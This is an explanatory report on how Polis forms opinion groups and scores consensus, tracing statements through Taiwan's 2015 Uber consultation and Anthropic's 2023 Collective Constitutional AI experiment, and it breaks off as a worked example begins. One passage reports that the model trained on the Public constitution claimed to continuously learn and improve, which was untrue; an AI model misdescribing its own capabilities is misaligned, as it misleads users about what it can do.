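# How Polis's group-aware consensus score selected statements in vTaiwan and Collective Constitutional AI

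## What Polis is and how it was used in Taiwan and by Anthropic

Polis is an open-source web application for consulting large numbers of people on a question. Participants vote on short statements, many written by other participants, and the software sorts voters into opinion groups based on their votes. Each statement then gets a group-aware consensus score, which is high only if the members of every group tend to agree with it. Polis dates from 2012, and governments, political movements, researchers and journalists have since run consultations with it. In 2015 vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation process, used Polis to look for common ground on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, used it to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans, and Anthropic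 trained a language model (the kind of software behind a chatbot) on the result.

### What a participant sees and does

A single Polis consultation is called a "conversation". It opens with a prompt from the organiser, the person or body that sets up and moderates it, above a card showing one statement. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) uses the toy example of a conversation about whether cats or dogs make the better pet, where a card might read "Dogs are more loyal". The participant chooses agree, disagree or pass, and the next card appears. A counter shows how many statements remain, and people can leave whenever they like. They can also add a statement of their own, up to 140 characters long, in a box below the card. Other participants can vote on it immediately or, under stricter settings, after the organiser approves it.

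Polis users cannot reply to each other's statements. In *Polis*, the developers' own account of the tool, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain that they deliberately left out threaded discussion because it lets individuals drag a conversation off topic. As a result, someone who half agrees with a statement has no way to say so, but can pass or write a better version and hope that others see it. The software uses only the votes on a statement, not its text, which is why Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without any adaptation.

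From the first statement to the final use, a conversation goes through six stages:

1. Statements: the organiser usually writes a few seed statements to start things off, participants add more, and the organiser accepts or rejects what they submit.
2. Votes: each participant votes on some of the statements, and the software records the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, leaving many cells empty.
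3. Groups: the software places people who voted alike near each other on a map and divides them into between two and five opinion groups.
4. Score: the software estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement and combines the estimates into one number.
5. Cut-off: the organiser decides how high a score, or how large a share of agreement, a statement needs in order to go forward.
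6. Use: the organiser turns the selected statements into something else, such as the agenda of a meeting or a set of instructions for training a model.

The votes are the only part of the process that comes entirely from participants. Participants and the organiser both write statements. Participants don't help design the formulas for grouping and scoring, and they have usually finished taking part by the time anyone sets a cut-off.

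### How vTaiwan began

On March 18, 2014, hundreds of young activists, most of them students, occupied Taiwan's legislature to protest a trade pact with Beijing and the ruling party's secrecy in pushing it through. The occupation lasted a little over three weeks and became known as the Sunflower Movement. Programmers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a volunteer community that builds open-source tools for government transparency, worked closely with the protesters and emerged with more public credibility than the government. In December 2014 Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of digital policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally. Within weeks, volunteers set up vTaiwan (the "v" stands for virtual).

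vTaiwan did not use Polis at first. Its first topic was a law on closely held companies, and Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, reports that the consultation opened on February 1, 2015 and that parliament adopted the consensus position on May 1. The discussion ran on an ordinary web forum. Three volunteers moderated it full time, and a few dozen people typically contributed. Around the same time, g0v used Polis to break a deadlock in its own community, and vTaiwan then switched to Polis. Barry reports that participation grew a hundredfold.

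The organisers intended the online vote to be part of a longer process, which Barry describes in four phases. Organisers first spread the Polis conversation through Facebook advertisements and stakeholders' networks. Then, in a broadcast public meeting, scholars and officials respond to the points that emerged. Next, civil society and government jointly run a face-to-face meeting of stakeholders, which remote participants can watch. Finally, the government either commits itself to the points of consensus or explains, point by point, why it cannot yet carry them out. *Conversation Networks* (2025) adds small facilitated discussions before the vote, which help to produce varied and well-made statements. The aim throughout is what Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, in *vTaiwan*, call "rough consensus", a term used in open-source software to mean that a proposal can go ahead without unanimity.

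Miller's BBC report *Crossing Divides* describes a vTaiwan meeting in July 2019 on regulating electric vehicles. Participants discussed only issues that Polis had already marked as ones most people agreed on, so the selection of statements set the meeting's agenda before it began.

The government's obligation to act on the outcome is less clear than the four phases suggest. Tsai offered binding consultation at the hackathon, and she later described a rule under which an online consensus settled an issue and livestreamed meetings were held only if no consensus had formed. Yet PDIS's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, a 2019 article on a government website, states that the government has no obligation to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. The promise was therefore political and depended on ministers' willingness to keep it. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) counts more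 than 28 cases and reports that 80% of them led to "some decisive government action", but it doesn't define "decisive".

### The Uber consultation of 2015

Uber had arrived in Taiwan in 2013. Miller reports that taxi drivers were angry because the company did not require its drivers to hold a professional licence or carry the same kind of insurance, and did not pay the same taxes as local firms. Passengers liked the lower fares and convenience. The prompt was about whether UberX, Uber's service in which people drive passengers in private cars, had to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies.

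*UberX 自用車載客*, a page that preserves the Chinese text of the conversation, also gives the instructions. Participants were to begin each statement with "I feel", put separate feelings into separate statements, and not write questions. A note at the end told them that the system was meant to find the variety of groups and the opinions that several sides shared, not to count participants, so a single point on the map could stand for many people with the same view. Later accounts of the consultation that quote percentages of support tend to leave out this caveat.

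The organisers invited stakeholder groups, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and also recruited through ordinary and paid posts on social media. They aimed the advertisements at both sexes and a mix of regions, but the participants were volunteers, not a sample of the population. Official voting began on July 15 and lasted about a month. Moats and Tseng, who followed the conversation day by day, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes (about 27 per person) in *Sorting a Public?*. Small and colleagues give rounder figures consistent with these, but Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants.

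By the end the software had divided the participants into two groups, broadly for and against Uber, but nearly everyone agreed with some statements. According to Miller, there was 95% support for a statement that the government should use the occasion to push taxis towards Uber's quality of service. Such statements set the agenda for a livestreamed meeting on August 27, 2015, with representatives of Uber, the ministries, Taipei's largest taxi operator and a taxi drivers' association. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who helped to moderate the meeting and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said 1,875 people attended, presumably most of them online. In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus.

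*vTaiwan*, a case page by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, presents Uber as the first test of the process. Barry counts it as the twelfth topic, and the company-law consultation certainly came earlier, but the Uber case made Polis known. Later topics included online alcohol sales, which the parties had disputed for six years; the spread of intimate images without consent, on which a Polis survey ran in June and July 2017; and a law that lets financial technology firms try out services that existing rules do not cover.

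vTaiwan is now much smaller. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, published in 2025, it runs entirely on volunteers, without direct government support. Five to seven people are active in it, and its events draw about 50 participants on average. They still begin with a Polis vote and take the most divisive statements, rather than the most agreed ones, into a face-to-face discussion. One such event, in December 2024, dealt with the regulation of AI, and vTaiwan presented what came out of it at a consultation of Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission in March 2025. In August 2026 Gelauff's inventory of Polis platforms listed polis.tw, the Taiwanese version of the software that the volunteers use, with no end date.

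Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write that vTaiwan has engaged over 200,000 participants. Democracy Technologies gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. The first figure seems more likely to refer to the mailing list, since the Uber conversation had fewer than 2,000 voters.

### Constitutional AI and the experiment of 2023

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, then train it further to answer in the way they want. A common method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses a model for part of this judging and gives it a written list of principles, the constitution. Given two answers to the same question, the judging model picks the one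 that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training makes answers like that one more likely. The principles affect the finished model only through these comparisons during training, and it does not look them up when it replies to a user.

Because the principles are in ordinary language, people with no technical training can read them and, in theory, write them. This appealed to the Collective Intelligence Project, which explained in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that the method made it possible for the public to design a constitution.

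According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the two organisations used a survey firm, PureSpectrum, to recruit 1,002 adults in the United States, chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Race was not among the criteria because the firm's tools did not cover it. The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, since pilot runs without such a filter had produced poor data. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. If that figure is any guide to who would pass the screen, the experiment left out about four in ten adults, and nobody knows how they would have voted. The paper does not make this rough calculation.

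The participants learned from the instructions that their statements would become rules for training an AI chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements, about a quarter of which passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. That works out to 38 votes each, although Huang and colleagues report an average of 34.

The researchers made a list of 75 principles, the Public constitution, from the statements with the highest group-aware consensus. They then trained one model with the Public constitution and another with the Standard constitution, 58 principles that Anthropic had written and was using for its Claude models at the time. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds and the human comparisons that taught the models to be helpful, so any difference between the two models should come from the constitutions.

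This is a clean test of how a constitution affects a model, but it cannot show how much of the Public constitution came from the public. To test that, the researchers would have had to train a model on at least one more constitution built from the same votes, using, for example, a different cut-off or number of opinion groups. They did not do this. The omission matters more here than it would in Taiwan, where taxi companies and ministries met after the Uber vote and could still object to a badly chosen statement or change it. In the American experiment, the researchers merged and reworded the selected statements and used them in training without returning them to the participants.

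The developers of Polis hope to shift the power to set an agenda from the organisers of a consultation to its participants, and Barry holds that this has already happened, because anyone can enter a new statement. Moats and Tseng are more doubtful. They find more varied positions in the Uber statements than the two groups suggest, and suspect that a prompt inviting a yes or a no made two camps likely from the start. Gelauff, who compares 119 conversations, concludes that developers, organisers and participants all shape the results. Huang and colleagues list their own "subjective decision points". These accounts do not establish which results in Taiwan and in the American experiment came from the participants and which came from choices that developers and organisers made. The way to find out is to ask, at each stage in order, whether another reasonable choice would have selected different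 statements.

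## How statements are seeded, moderated and shown

Polis can select a statement only if somebody wrote it, the organiser let it into the conversation and enough participants saw it. The organiser alone decides which statements to let in, and the software uses a formula to choose which one each participant sees next.

### The organiser's tools

Seed statements give the first participants something to vote on and show them what a usable statement looks like. The organiser can add more at any time and can have the software show the seeds first.

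Under strict moderation, a participant's statement stays hidden until the organiser accepts it, so statements the organiser never reviews are never shown. Under permissive moderation, participants can vote on a statement immediately, and it stays open to votes unless the organiser rejects it. Gelauff notes that the statement's author is not told of the decision under either policy.

If the organiser rejects a statement after people have voted on it, the software sets that statement's column in the vote table to zero at the next recalculation, so the votes no longer affect the opinion groups. The votes remain in the data that the organiser can later publish. Gelauff counts 180,944 votes on statements that organisers later rejected. About 11% of these were automatic, because Polis records authors as agreeing with their own statements without asking them. In 18.5% of the cases Gelauff could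 assess, the author's votes on related statements suggested that they disagreed with their own statement.

Organisers cannot edit a statement. To fix a typo or clear up an ambiguity, they have to reject the original and enter a new version as a seed. The Computational Democracy Project also recommends rejecting a statement that makes two claims and submitting each claim separately. The new versions belong to the organiser's account, and the published data contain no link to the participant who had the idea.

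### What organisers do in practice

Gelauff searched the web for public mentions of Polis conversations and downloaded their voting data. Of 271 usable conversations, he analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period, which together had 6.9 million votes. The sample covers only organisers who published their data, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119 conversations, so it is not random. The data do not record when an organiser accepted or rejected a statement, so Gelauff inferred the timing from when other people's votes on it began and stopped.

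The median organiser wrote 23 seeds before voting opened, and the middle half wrote between 16 and 32. In the median conversation, these seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the end. In 61% of conversations, the organiser also added statements later. A majority of voters agreed with 70% of the opening seeds, compared with 84% of the participants' statements, so organisers seem to use seeds partly to introduce disputed positions. A typical seed has no advantage when the software identifies consensus.

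Gelauff could establish the moderation policy for 115 of the 119 conversations, and 59 of those (51%) were strict. In the wider set of 271, 37% of those with a known policy were strict. Gelauff separates conversations in which participants typically voted on nearly every available statement from open-ended ones, in which the median participant voted on 15%. Organisers rejected 48% of all statements submitted to the first kind and 45% of those submitted to the second. In the median conversation, they rejected only 14% in the first kind and 30% in the second. The overall rates are higher because a few large conversations were heavily moderated.

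Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already collected at least ten votes with others in the same conversation that had as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because they drew more passes (6.7 points more). Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from 1.0 points lower to 6.4 points higher). This pattern is consistent with organisers mainly removing confusing or off-topic statements. It is reassuring evidence that they were not rejecting opinions they disliked, but it covers only statements that stayed visible long enough to collect votes. Under strict moderation most rejected statements never get any votes, so this comparison would not detect an organiser who rejected them out of bias.

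Gelauff also found signs that organisers reworded participants' statements. About 10% of the statements organisers added mid-conversation were near-duplicates of something a participant had written earlier, while only 0.2% resembled something a participant wrote afterwards. If the similarity were a coincidence, the two figures should be about equal.

### The Uber conversation

In the Uber consultation, moderators cut nearly 200 statements to 98. Small and colleagues say the rejected statements were unclear or irrelevant, or repeated a sentiment already in the conversation. They add that Polis could not yet prioritise some statements over others, so they advised moderators to cut more aggressively than they would advise now, to avoid wasting participants' time.

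Moats and Tseng list the first 145 of the 196 statements in an appendix, with the account that entered each one and whether it survived. They give no totals, but a count of the entries shows that the moderator's account entered 46 statements, of which 44 survived, and participants entered 99, of which 36 survived. Even if participants entered every later survivor, the moderator's account entered 44 of the final 98 statements, or 45%, assuming that both papers rely on the same moderation record.

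Fifteen of the moderator's statements date from before official voting began on July 15. Some were about identity, such as "I am a Taxi driver", and others gave positions on issues such as tax, insurance and surge pricing. The moderator also seems to have tried to keep the statements balanced. When an early participant wrote that Uber was a matchmaking platform and belonged to the IT industry, the moderator's account added a statement that Uber belonged to the service industry because it employed drivers.

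After the first day of voting, the moderator entered 27 statements, most of them rewordings. About two thirds cover the same subject as a participant's statement that the moderator rejected. Many of the changes were harmless. One only made clear that a demand for government control of drivers' profiles concerned Uber drivers. Others changed the meaning, at least in Moats and Tseng's translation. One participant wrote that taxi drivers would find a way to survive, as they had in the past by joining occupational associations. The moderator replaced this with a statement that it was good that Uber challenged the tradition of having to join those associations.

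On the second day, several participants posted long complaints that the government had failed to enforce its own order suspending Uber. The moderator rejected them, possibly for their length, and the moderator's account entered six shorter statements critical of Uber within twenty minutes. One was that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens did not need to express their opinions on the matter. Moats and Tseng think it was probably a shorter version of the complaints, but none of the complaints had said that the public need not be consulted. By the end, this statement, probably written by the moderator, had drawn more disagreement than any other, and Small and colleagues list it as the one most typical of the anti-Uber group.

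Other rejections were routine, such as those of four identical statements praising Uber's convenience and quality, which two accounts submitted within five minutes. But the moderator also rejected "I think both Uber and Taxi companies should follow the law", a short, relevant statement that both sides might well have agreed with. The appendix gives no reasons for individual decisions.

Reading the statements in order, Moats and Tseng also noticed that many looked like replies to earlier ones, although the instructions discouraged this. A wave of praise for Uber's prices was followed by criticism of its pricing, then more praise. The statements became more plainly for or against Uber shortly after the number of groups identified by the software settled at two. Moats and Tseng cannot tell whether participants were reacting to the map of groups or whether the split was already developing.

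### Moderation in the American experiment

Moderators rejected about 76% of the statements that participants submitted in 2023, leaving 275 of 1,127. That rate is well above the 64% for participants' statements in the Uber appendix and the rates in Gelauff's conversations. Huang and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance, drawing on published guidance from the Computational Democracy Project and the Crowd Wisdom Project, which hosts its own Polis conversations. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand, but they do not report how many they removed for each reason. Participants lost little if most of the rejected statements were duplicates or filler from paid respondents, but they may have lost more if many were rejected as "irrelevant".

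When possible, the researchers rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." A rewritten submission may count as a rejection plus a new statement, so the 76% probably overstates how many ideas disappeared.

The irrelevant statements included "The AI should report illegal activity" and one asking that the AI be up to date with all current events. Huang and colleagues removed these because a constitution could not achieve them. The model had no means of reporting anything, and keeping it current would have required other mechanisms. This is a sensible reason not to train on a statement, but a weaker reason to stop people from voting on it. A vote would have shown how many Americans wanted an AI that reports crimes, which might help a developer decide whether to build one.

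The researchers did not apply the feasibility test consistently, either. They accepted a statement that became the principle "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", although a constitution cannot make a model learn from its mistakes. When they asked the model trained on the resulting constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to continuously learn and improve. The model trained on the Standard constitution correctly said it could not.

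Other organisers use different moderation rules. The protocol in the University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* also excludes factual claims that are hard to verify. In Taiwan, that rule would have removed the statement that Uber drivers drive more carefully than taxi drivers, which was one of the ten statements most typical of the pro-Uber group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* warns moderators against removing opinions merely for seeming extreme, because half the population may share them.

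### Tracing the 21 seeds

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project started the conversation with 21 seed statements. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things that were out of scope. The researchers modelled seven of the seeds on principles in the Standard constitution and tagged eight as potentially controversial; two were in both groups. They concede that their choice of seeds was subjective but think it unlikely to have materially affected the result, because the conversation ended with 275 statements and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds.

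Their appendices make it possible to check this by following each seed through the table of merged statements into the Public constitution. Nine of the 21 seeds are there:

| What the seed asked of the AI | Modelled on the Standard constitution? | Participants' statements behind the same principle |
|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | No | 1 |
| Not say racist or sexist things | No | 2 |
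| Not be threatening or aggressive | Yes | 0 |
| Not cause harm to the user or anyone else | No | 1 |
| Act in accordance with universal human equality | Yes | 1 |
| Respect rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | Yes | 0 |
| Not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes | 0 |
| Not act in a way that might threaten humanity | Yes | 1 |
| Not give information unless very confident of it | No | 0 |

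Five of the nine seeds are among the seven modelled on the Standard constitution. The other two of those seven, on conspiracy theories and non-Western perspectives, were also tagged "controversial", and none of the eight seeds with that tag clearly became a principle. The conspiracy theory seed is a borderline case, because one principle is that the model should not expand on conspiracy theories, but that principle is worded differently and seems to come from a participant. Counting this seed would bring the total to ten.

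Seed statements were about as likely as statements overall to contribute to the Public constitution. Judging from the 75 principles and the table of merged statements, about 113 of the 275 statements (41%) contributed, compared with 43% of the seeds. The constitution omits the researchers' seed about balancing both sides of controversial political issues but includes a participant's similar statement about reflecting both sides of the political spectrum.

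The votes clearly did some filtering. The researchers included seed statements on free speech, the needs of marginalised communities and support for democracy, but participants did not agree widely enough on any of them for it to enter the constitution. Sixty-six of the 75 principles contain no seed, so Huang and colleagues are mostly right that the seeds had little effect on the constitution's content.

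Their reason is less convincing. The score depends on the share of voters who agree, so the number of votes a seed collected hardly matters. The researchers' decision to put it on the list matters more. Four principles rest on a seed alone, and one of them, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", is identical to a principle in the Standard constitution. Huang and colleagues describe the public's principles as largely "self-generated" and report an overlap of roughly 50% in concepts between the two constitutions. Five of the public's principles came at least partly from Anthropic's constitution, by way of the seeds, which accounts for a small part of that overlap.

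Participants might have proposed the popular seeds anyway. Direct evidence exists for five of the nine, because participants' statements on the same theme went into the same principle. The constitution cannot show whether participants would have proposed the other four, because moderators removed duplicates. If fifty people had written that the AI should not be aggressive, the moderators should have rejected all fifty as repeats of the seed. Checking for such statements would require the list of rejected submissions.

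Seeds can also influence what people write. The researchers' version of Polis required participants to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, or on all available statements if there were fewer than 30. Only the 21 seeds were available at the start, so the first people to add a statement had to vote on all of them. The pilots suggest that such examples matter a good deal, at least for keeping people on topic. The researchers could not measure the seeds' effect on content because they did not give different seeds to randomly chosen groups of participants.

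### How Polis chooses the next statement

Few participants vote on every statement. In 2023 the average participant voted on 38 of the 275 statements, or about one in seven. Routing, the rule that picks the next statement, therefore determines most of what a participant reads.

Polis gives each statement a priority and draws the next one at random from those the participant has not voted on, with chances in proportion to priority. The formula, as Small and colleagues published it and Gelauff confirmed from the code, is:

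priority = [ a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5)) ]²

S is the number of votes on the statement so far. The four terms work as follows:

- **Agreement, a.** This is the estimated share of voters who agree, computed as (agree votes + 1) / (S + 2). It starts at one half and approaches zero if nobody agrees.
- **Passes, 1 − p.** Here p is the estimated share who pass, computed in the same way. A statement that most people skip loses priority.
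- **Extremity, 1 + E.** E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the opinion map. It is high for statements that separate the groups.
- **Novelty, 1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5).** This equals 9 for a new statement, 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then sinks towards 1. It gives new statements a chance to collect votes.

Squaring the product widens all the differences. The table gives some worked examples, with extremity held equal throughout:

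| Votes so far | Priority relative to a new statement |
|---|---|
| 3 agree | 3.2 |
| 3 disagree | 0.20 |
| 3 pass | 0.012 |
| 10 agree | 1.3 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 0.37 |
| 10 disagree | 0.010 |

After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, and after 30 votes the ratio is 961. Yet the two statements may carry the same information. If everybody rejects "The AI should lie", they would presumably accept "The AI should not lie", but Polis shows the second far more often. A statement can also lose priority through chance in its early votes. If its first three voters all pass, its priority drops to about an eightieth of a new statement's and may take a long time to recover.

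The Computational Democracy Project's explanations of routing are slightly inconsistent. One of its pages says routing favors divisive statements because consensus statements reveal less about the groups, while its *Comment Routing* also lists the potential to foster consensus. The formula includes both factors, which work against each other. With ten votes each, an evenly split statement needs a value of 1 + E about 1.8 times as high to match the priority of a unanimously popular one.

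According to Gelauff, Polis did not use these weights until January 2018, and a bug disabled them from March 2025 to July 2026. In both periods, every statement had the same priority. For the roughly 16 months of the bug, the published formula did not describe what participants saw, although People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* presents the formula as a model of openness and quotes Polis's founder, Colin Megill, as saying, "We will know exactly what gets recommended". Still, Gelauff could find the bug only because the code is public.

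The Uber conversation of 2015 falls in the first uniform period. Once a statement was in the conversation, it had the same chance of being shown as any other, and early statements had an advantage only because they were available for longer. Routing therefore cannot explain which statements did well, except indirectly, because the developers advised heavier moderation in its absence.

The American experiment took place in the weighted period. Huang and colleagues used a modified version of Polis and do not discuss routing, but nothing in their paper suggests that they changed this part. If the formula applied, participants mostly read statements that earlier participants had liked, and each of them read up to 30 before writing their own. Gelauff suggests that reading many agreeable statements may lead people to make their own agreeable too. He proposes testing this by comparing conversations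 from the period of the bug with others. Nobody has yet made this comparison, so part of the broad agreement in the 2023 data could be due to the order in which people read statements.

### Who set the agenda

Polis's developers hope that participants will set the agenda, but in their main example of consensus emerging on its own, the issue was already among the statements when participants arrived. The example is the Uber case, in which both sides came to favour liability insurance. The moderator's account had entered statements on insurance for drivers and for passengers about two weeks before official voting began. A participant proposed nearly the same thing about passengers on July 16, and the moderator rejected it, presumably as a repeat. The demand was still genuine, since people raised insurance themselves and voted for it.

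The other statements that Small and colleagues quote can be matched to Moats and Tseng's appendix in the same way, but only approximately, because the two papers use different translations. Nine of the ten statements most typical of the anti-Uber group appear to come from the moderator's account, compared with at least three of the ten most typical of the pro-Uber group. One likely reason is that opponents of Uber often wrote long, angry paragraphs that broke the rules on format, and the moderator condensed them. This may have kept their views from dropping out altogether, but it meant that voters saw the group's position largely in the moderator's words.

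Participants in Taiwan wrote about ten of the 15 statements with the broadest agreement, apparently including the famous one that the government should use Uber's challenge to raise the quality of taxis. Two of the others were reworked from participants' submissions. Participants therefore put items on the agenda that the organisers had not. In the American experiment, participants supplied most of the constitution.

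In both cases, moderators could keep out any statement a participant submitted. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators", and the Computational Democracy Project says in its methods guide that Polis "both depicts and produces the public will". Researchers could measure how much the moderators' judgement mattered. Polis's data export keeps the rejected statements, so a second team could moderate the same submissions under the same criteria and count how many of the 98 or the 275 accepted statements it would also accept. Neither Small and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report trying this.

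## How votes are turned into opinion groups

Every group-aware consensus score depends on who is in which opinion group, and the software recalculates the groups as new votes come in.

### Filling the empty cells

In the vote table, Polis codes an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Gelauff found that the database uses the opposite signs for agree and disagree. This can mislead anyone who reanalyses the data, but it does not affect the groups, because reversing every sign only rotates the map 180 degrees.

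Most cells in the vote table are empty. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) lists the Uber data as 49,996 votes by 1,921 participants on 197 statements, so 13% of the cells hold a vote. Polis formed the groups from a smaller table of 98 statements and 1,238 participants. Even if every vote had fallen within that table, nearly 60% of its cells would have been empty.

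The next step needs a number in every cell, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes the statement received. Suppose 100 people vote on a statement, and 80 agree, 10 disagree and 10 pass. The average is 0.7, so Polis enters 0.7 for everyone who didn't vote on it. Polis then subtracts the average from every value in the column. An agree vote becomes 0.3, a pass −0.7, a disagree vote −1.7 and a filled gap 0.

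Passing on a statement therefore affects a participant's position on the map, while not voting on it has no effect. On a popular statement, a pass moves the participant in the same direction as a disagree vote, though less far, which someone who passed because the wording confused them probably wouldn't expect.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling in missing votes attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. This objection seems stronger against systems that predict each person's missing votes than against Polis, which gives everyone the same neutral value. Polis also uses these values only to form the groups, and the score counts only votes that people cast.

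Filling in missing votes can change the groups a great deal. Lequeu and colleagues tested several methods of predicting missing votes on data from Polis and two similar platforms. They grouped participants who had cast at least ten votes, first using only the real votes and then using the real and predicted votes together. They scored how well the two groupings matched on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means identical. The best method averaged 22.9. Part of the mismatch may come from the first grouping, which also rests on sparse data. They did not test Polis's method of filling gaps with column averages, so the size of the effect in Polis is unknown.

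### The seven-vote minimum

A participant with only one or two votes would have a row made up almost entirely of averages. Polis leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of the grouping because they would clump together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they tuned it by experience. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" that is sometimes stricter than seven. Gelauff notes that participants who had at some point voted on every available statement stay in even with fewer votes, and that the software makes allowances for very small conversations.

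The rule affects many people. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only 8.5% came back for a second. In the Uber conversation, the software kept 1,238 participants out of 1,737 or 1,921 (sources disagree on the total), so it excluded either 29% or 36%. These people belonged to no group, so their votes could not affect any score that Polis calculates from the groups.

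### Drawing the map

With 98 statements, each participant's row is a list of 98 numbers, or a point in a 98-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, so Polis reduces it to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. PCA first finds the line along which the points are most spread out, then a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. These two lines become the axes of the map.

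Each axis is a weighted mix of all the statements. If people who agree that Uber drivers are safer also tend to agree that Uber is cheaper, and others tend to reject both, the two statements get large weights of the same sign on the same axis. Votes on a statement that nearly everyone agrees with vary little, so it hardly affects the map. People who vote alike usually sit close together on the map.

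Grossi points out that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data. PCA can still show which answers tend to go together, but the distances depend partly on how votes are coded as numbers. Polis codes a pass as 0, exactly halfway between agreement and disagreement, which may not be what the participant means.

The filled-in averages cause another problem. Because each gap counts as zero after the subtraction, people with few votes land near the centre even if their opinions are extreme. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by

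√(C / Cp)

where C is the total number of statements and Cp is the number that participant p voted on. In a conversation with 98 statements, someone who voted on all of them stays put, someone who voted on 49 moves 1.4 times as far out, and someone with seven votes moves 3.7 times as far out. Small and colleagues added the square root because C/Cp alone, which would be 14 for the person with seven votes, pushed people out too far in tests.

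Even the softer version assumes that a person's first votes are typical of how they would vote on the rest. Small and colleagues acknowledge that weighted routing breaks this assumption, because the statements people see first tend to be those that separate the groups. They call the whole approach to missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". The Uber conversation avoided the routing problem because it took place before weighted routing was introduced.

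Small and colleagues also report a bug that made the software count every statement rejected by moderators as one the participant had voted on. In a heavily moderated conversation, this brought the correction factor close to 1, so it had almost no effect. Both the Uber conversation and the American experiment were heavily moderated. Assuming that C also included the rejected statements, a rough calculation suggests the bug would have reduced the factor from 3.7 to about 1.4 for someone with seven votes in the Uber conversation, and from 2.7 to about 1.1 for someone with 38 votes in the American experiment. Small and colleagues promised a fix in 2021, but it is unclear when the bug first appeared and whether the fix came before the 2023 experiment.

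The bug probably mattered less with two groups than with three or more. The correction moves people straight out from the centre, so few people change groups if the border between two groups runs close to the centre. With more groups, infrequent voters in the middle could form a group of their own, mainly because they all left early.

### Dividing the map into groups

Polis divides the map with k-means, a method that dates from the 1960s and needs to know the number of groups, k, in advance. It works in a loop:

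1. Place k centres on the map.
2. Assign every point to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

Each round reduces the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres, or leaves it unchanged.

The software runs k-means at two levels. It first sorts participants into up to 100 small clusters, mainly so that it sends less data to people's screens. It then combines the small clusters into opinion groups, trying every number of groups from 2 to 5. The maximum is lower for small conversations. Gelauff gives it as 2 plus one for every 12 in the count, up to 5. "Count" probably means the number of points on the map, in which case five groups are possible from 36 points. Yang and Bachmann report that vTaiwan's 2024 conversation on AI regulation, with 104 online voters, produced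 five groups, an average of at most about 21 people per group.

To choose between the candidates, Polis uses the silhouette coefficient. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's coefficient is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A value near 1 means the point lies well inside its group, 0 means it is on the border, and a negative value means it is closer to another group than to its own. The average over all points measures how well separated the groups are. Polis looks for the k with the highest average, but it switches to a new k only after that k has had the highest average in four calculations in a row. Otherwise the number of groups on participants' screens might keep changing, especially early on, when a few votes can shift the map.

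The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to find groups, and defends k-means as limited but predictable and easy to interpret. The main limitation, according to a course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, is that k-means works best when groups are round and of similar size, and can cut a long group in two or let a large group absorb a small, dense one. Grossi adds that some people may be far from the centre of their group, which makes the group a poor summary of their views. He suggests that platforms consider "fair clustering" methods, which try to prevent this.

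K-means finds groups even where none exist, and Polis always looks for at least two. Anthropic reported that participants in the American experiment largely agreed about most of the statements, but that Polis still divided them into two groups. The published picture of the groups, which uses the raw data from before the researchers removed invalid participants and statements, shows clear differences on some statements. However, groups formed from votes will always differ somewhat in their votes. One could test whether the division was real by shuffling each statement's votes among the participants, which breaks any link between statements, and checking whether the resulting groups are equally well separated.

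### An example with six participants

Six participants, A to F, vote on four statements about pets:

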